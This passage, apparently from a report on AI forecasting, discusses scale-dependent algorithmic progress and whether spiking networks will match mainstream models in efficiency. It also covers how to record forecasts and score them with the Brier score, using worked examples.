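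However, the models leave out gains that appear only when engineers train larger networks. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of Gundlach and colleagues' work, states that such gains make up most of the past decade's improvement in the efficiency of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. If so, automated researchers might run out of computing power before they run out of ideas. Epoch AI leans toward this view but still gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of progress in a year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that the same evidence can support arguments for or against a runaway. It also treats the evidence as a weak reason to distrust any extrapolation from past algorithmic progress.

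Forecasters could at least notice if m changes. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of mainstream progress, and under moderate noise their method detected it within two or three months. It also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations without any acceleration, so an alarm justifies a closer look but not a new forecast. Brain-inspired methods don't have nearly enough comparable scores for such a test, so a change in b might go unnoticed for years.

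AI-run research could bring parity earlier or later, so it mainly widens the range of plausible dates. The forecast for the example target can stay at 5%.

### Recording and scoring the forecast

The forecaster should record the probability with the date, the values of G, b and m, and the likelihood ratios. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, readers can use this record to find which assumption failed. Astral Codex Ten could identify what went wrong in the biological-anchors forecast only because Cotra had published each input separately.

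A ten-year forecast takes a long time to check. The Delphi panel rated the validation of forecasts as its most important question and long-term forecasting as the least feasible to study. Interim targets help with both. If m = 6, a gap of 100 should shrink to 22 in three years with b = 10, but grow to 800 with b = 3. A research group could measure the gap now and at the end of 2029 by training a spiking network and a mainstream one to the same score and comparing how much electricity each uses. The two predictions are so far apart that even a rough measurement would show which is closer.

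The standard way to score a set of forecasts is the Brier score, which averages the squared-error penalty over all of them:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. Lower is better. The rule rewards honesty. Somebody who believes the probability is p but states q expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

and this is smallest when q equals p, so exaggerating doesn't pay.

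One unlikely event is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because forecasts of 5% and 1% both look excellent if spiking networks miss the target. A useful test needs perhaps twenty targets with different methods, tasks and dates, including some that are likely to be met within three years.

The score also needs a comparison. Suppose four of twenty targets come true. Someone who knew only the average rate and gave every target a 20% chance has a Brier score of 0.16. A forecaster who gave 60% to the four that happened and 10% to each of the others has a score of 0.04, which is better. The indicators aren't helping if a forecaster who has all of them can't beat the person who knew only the average.
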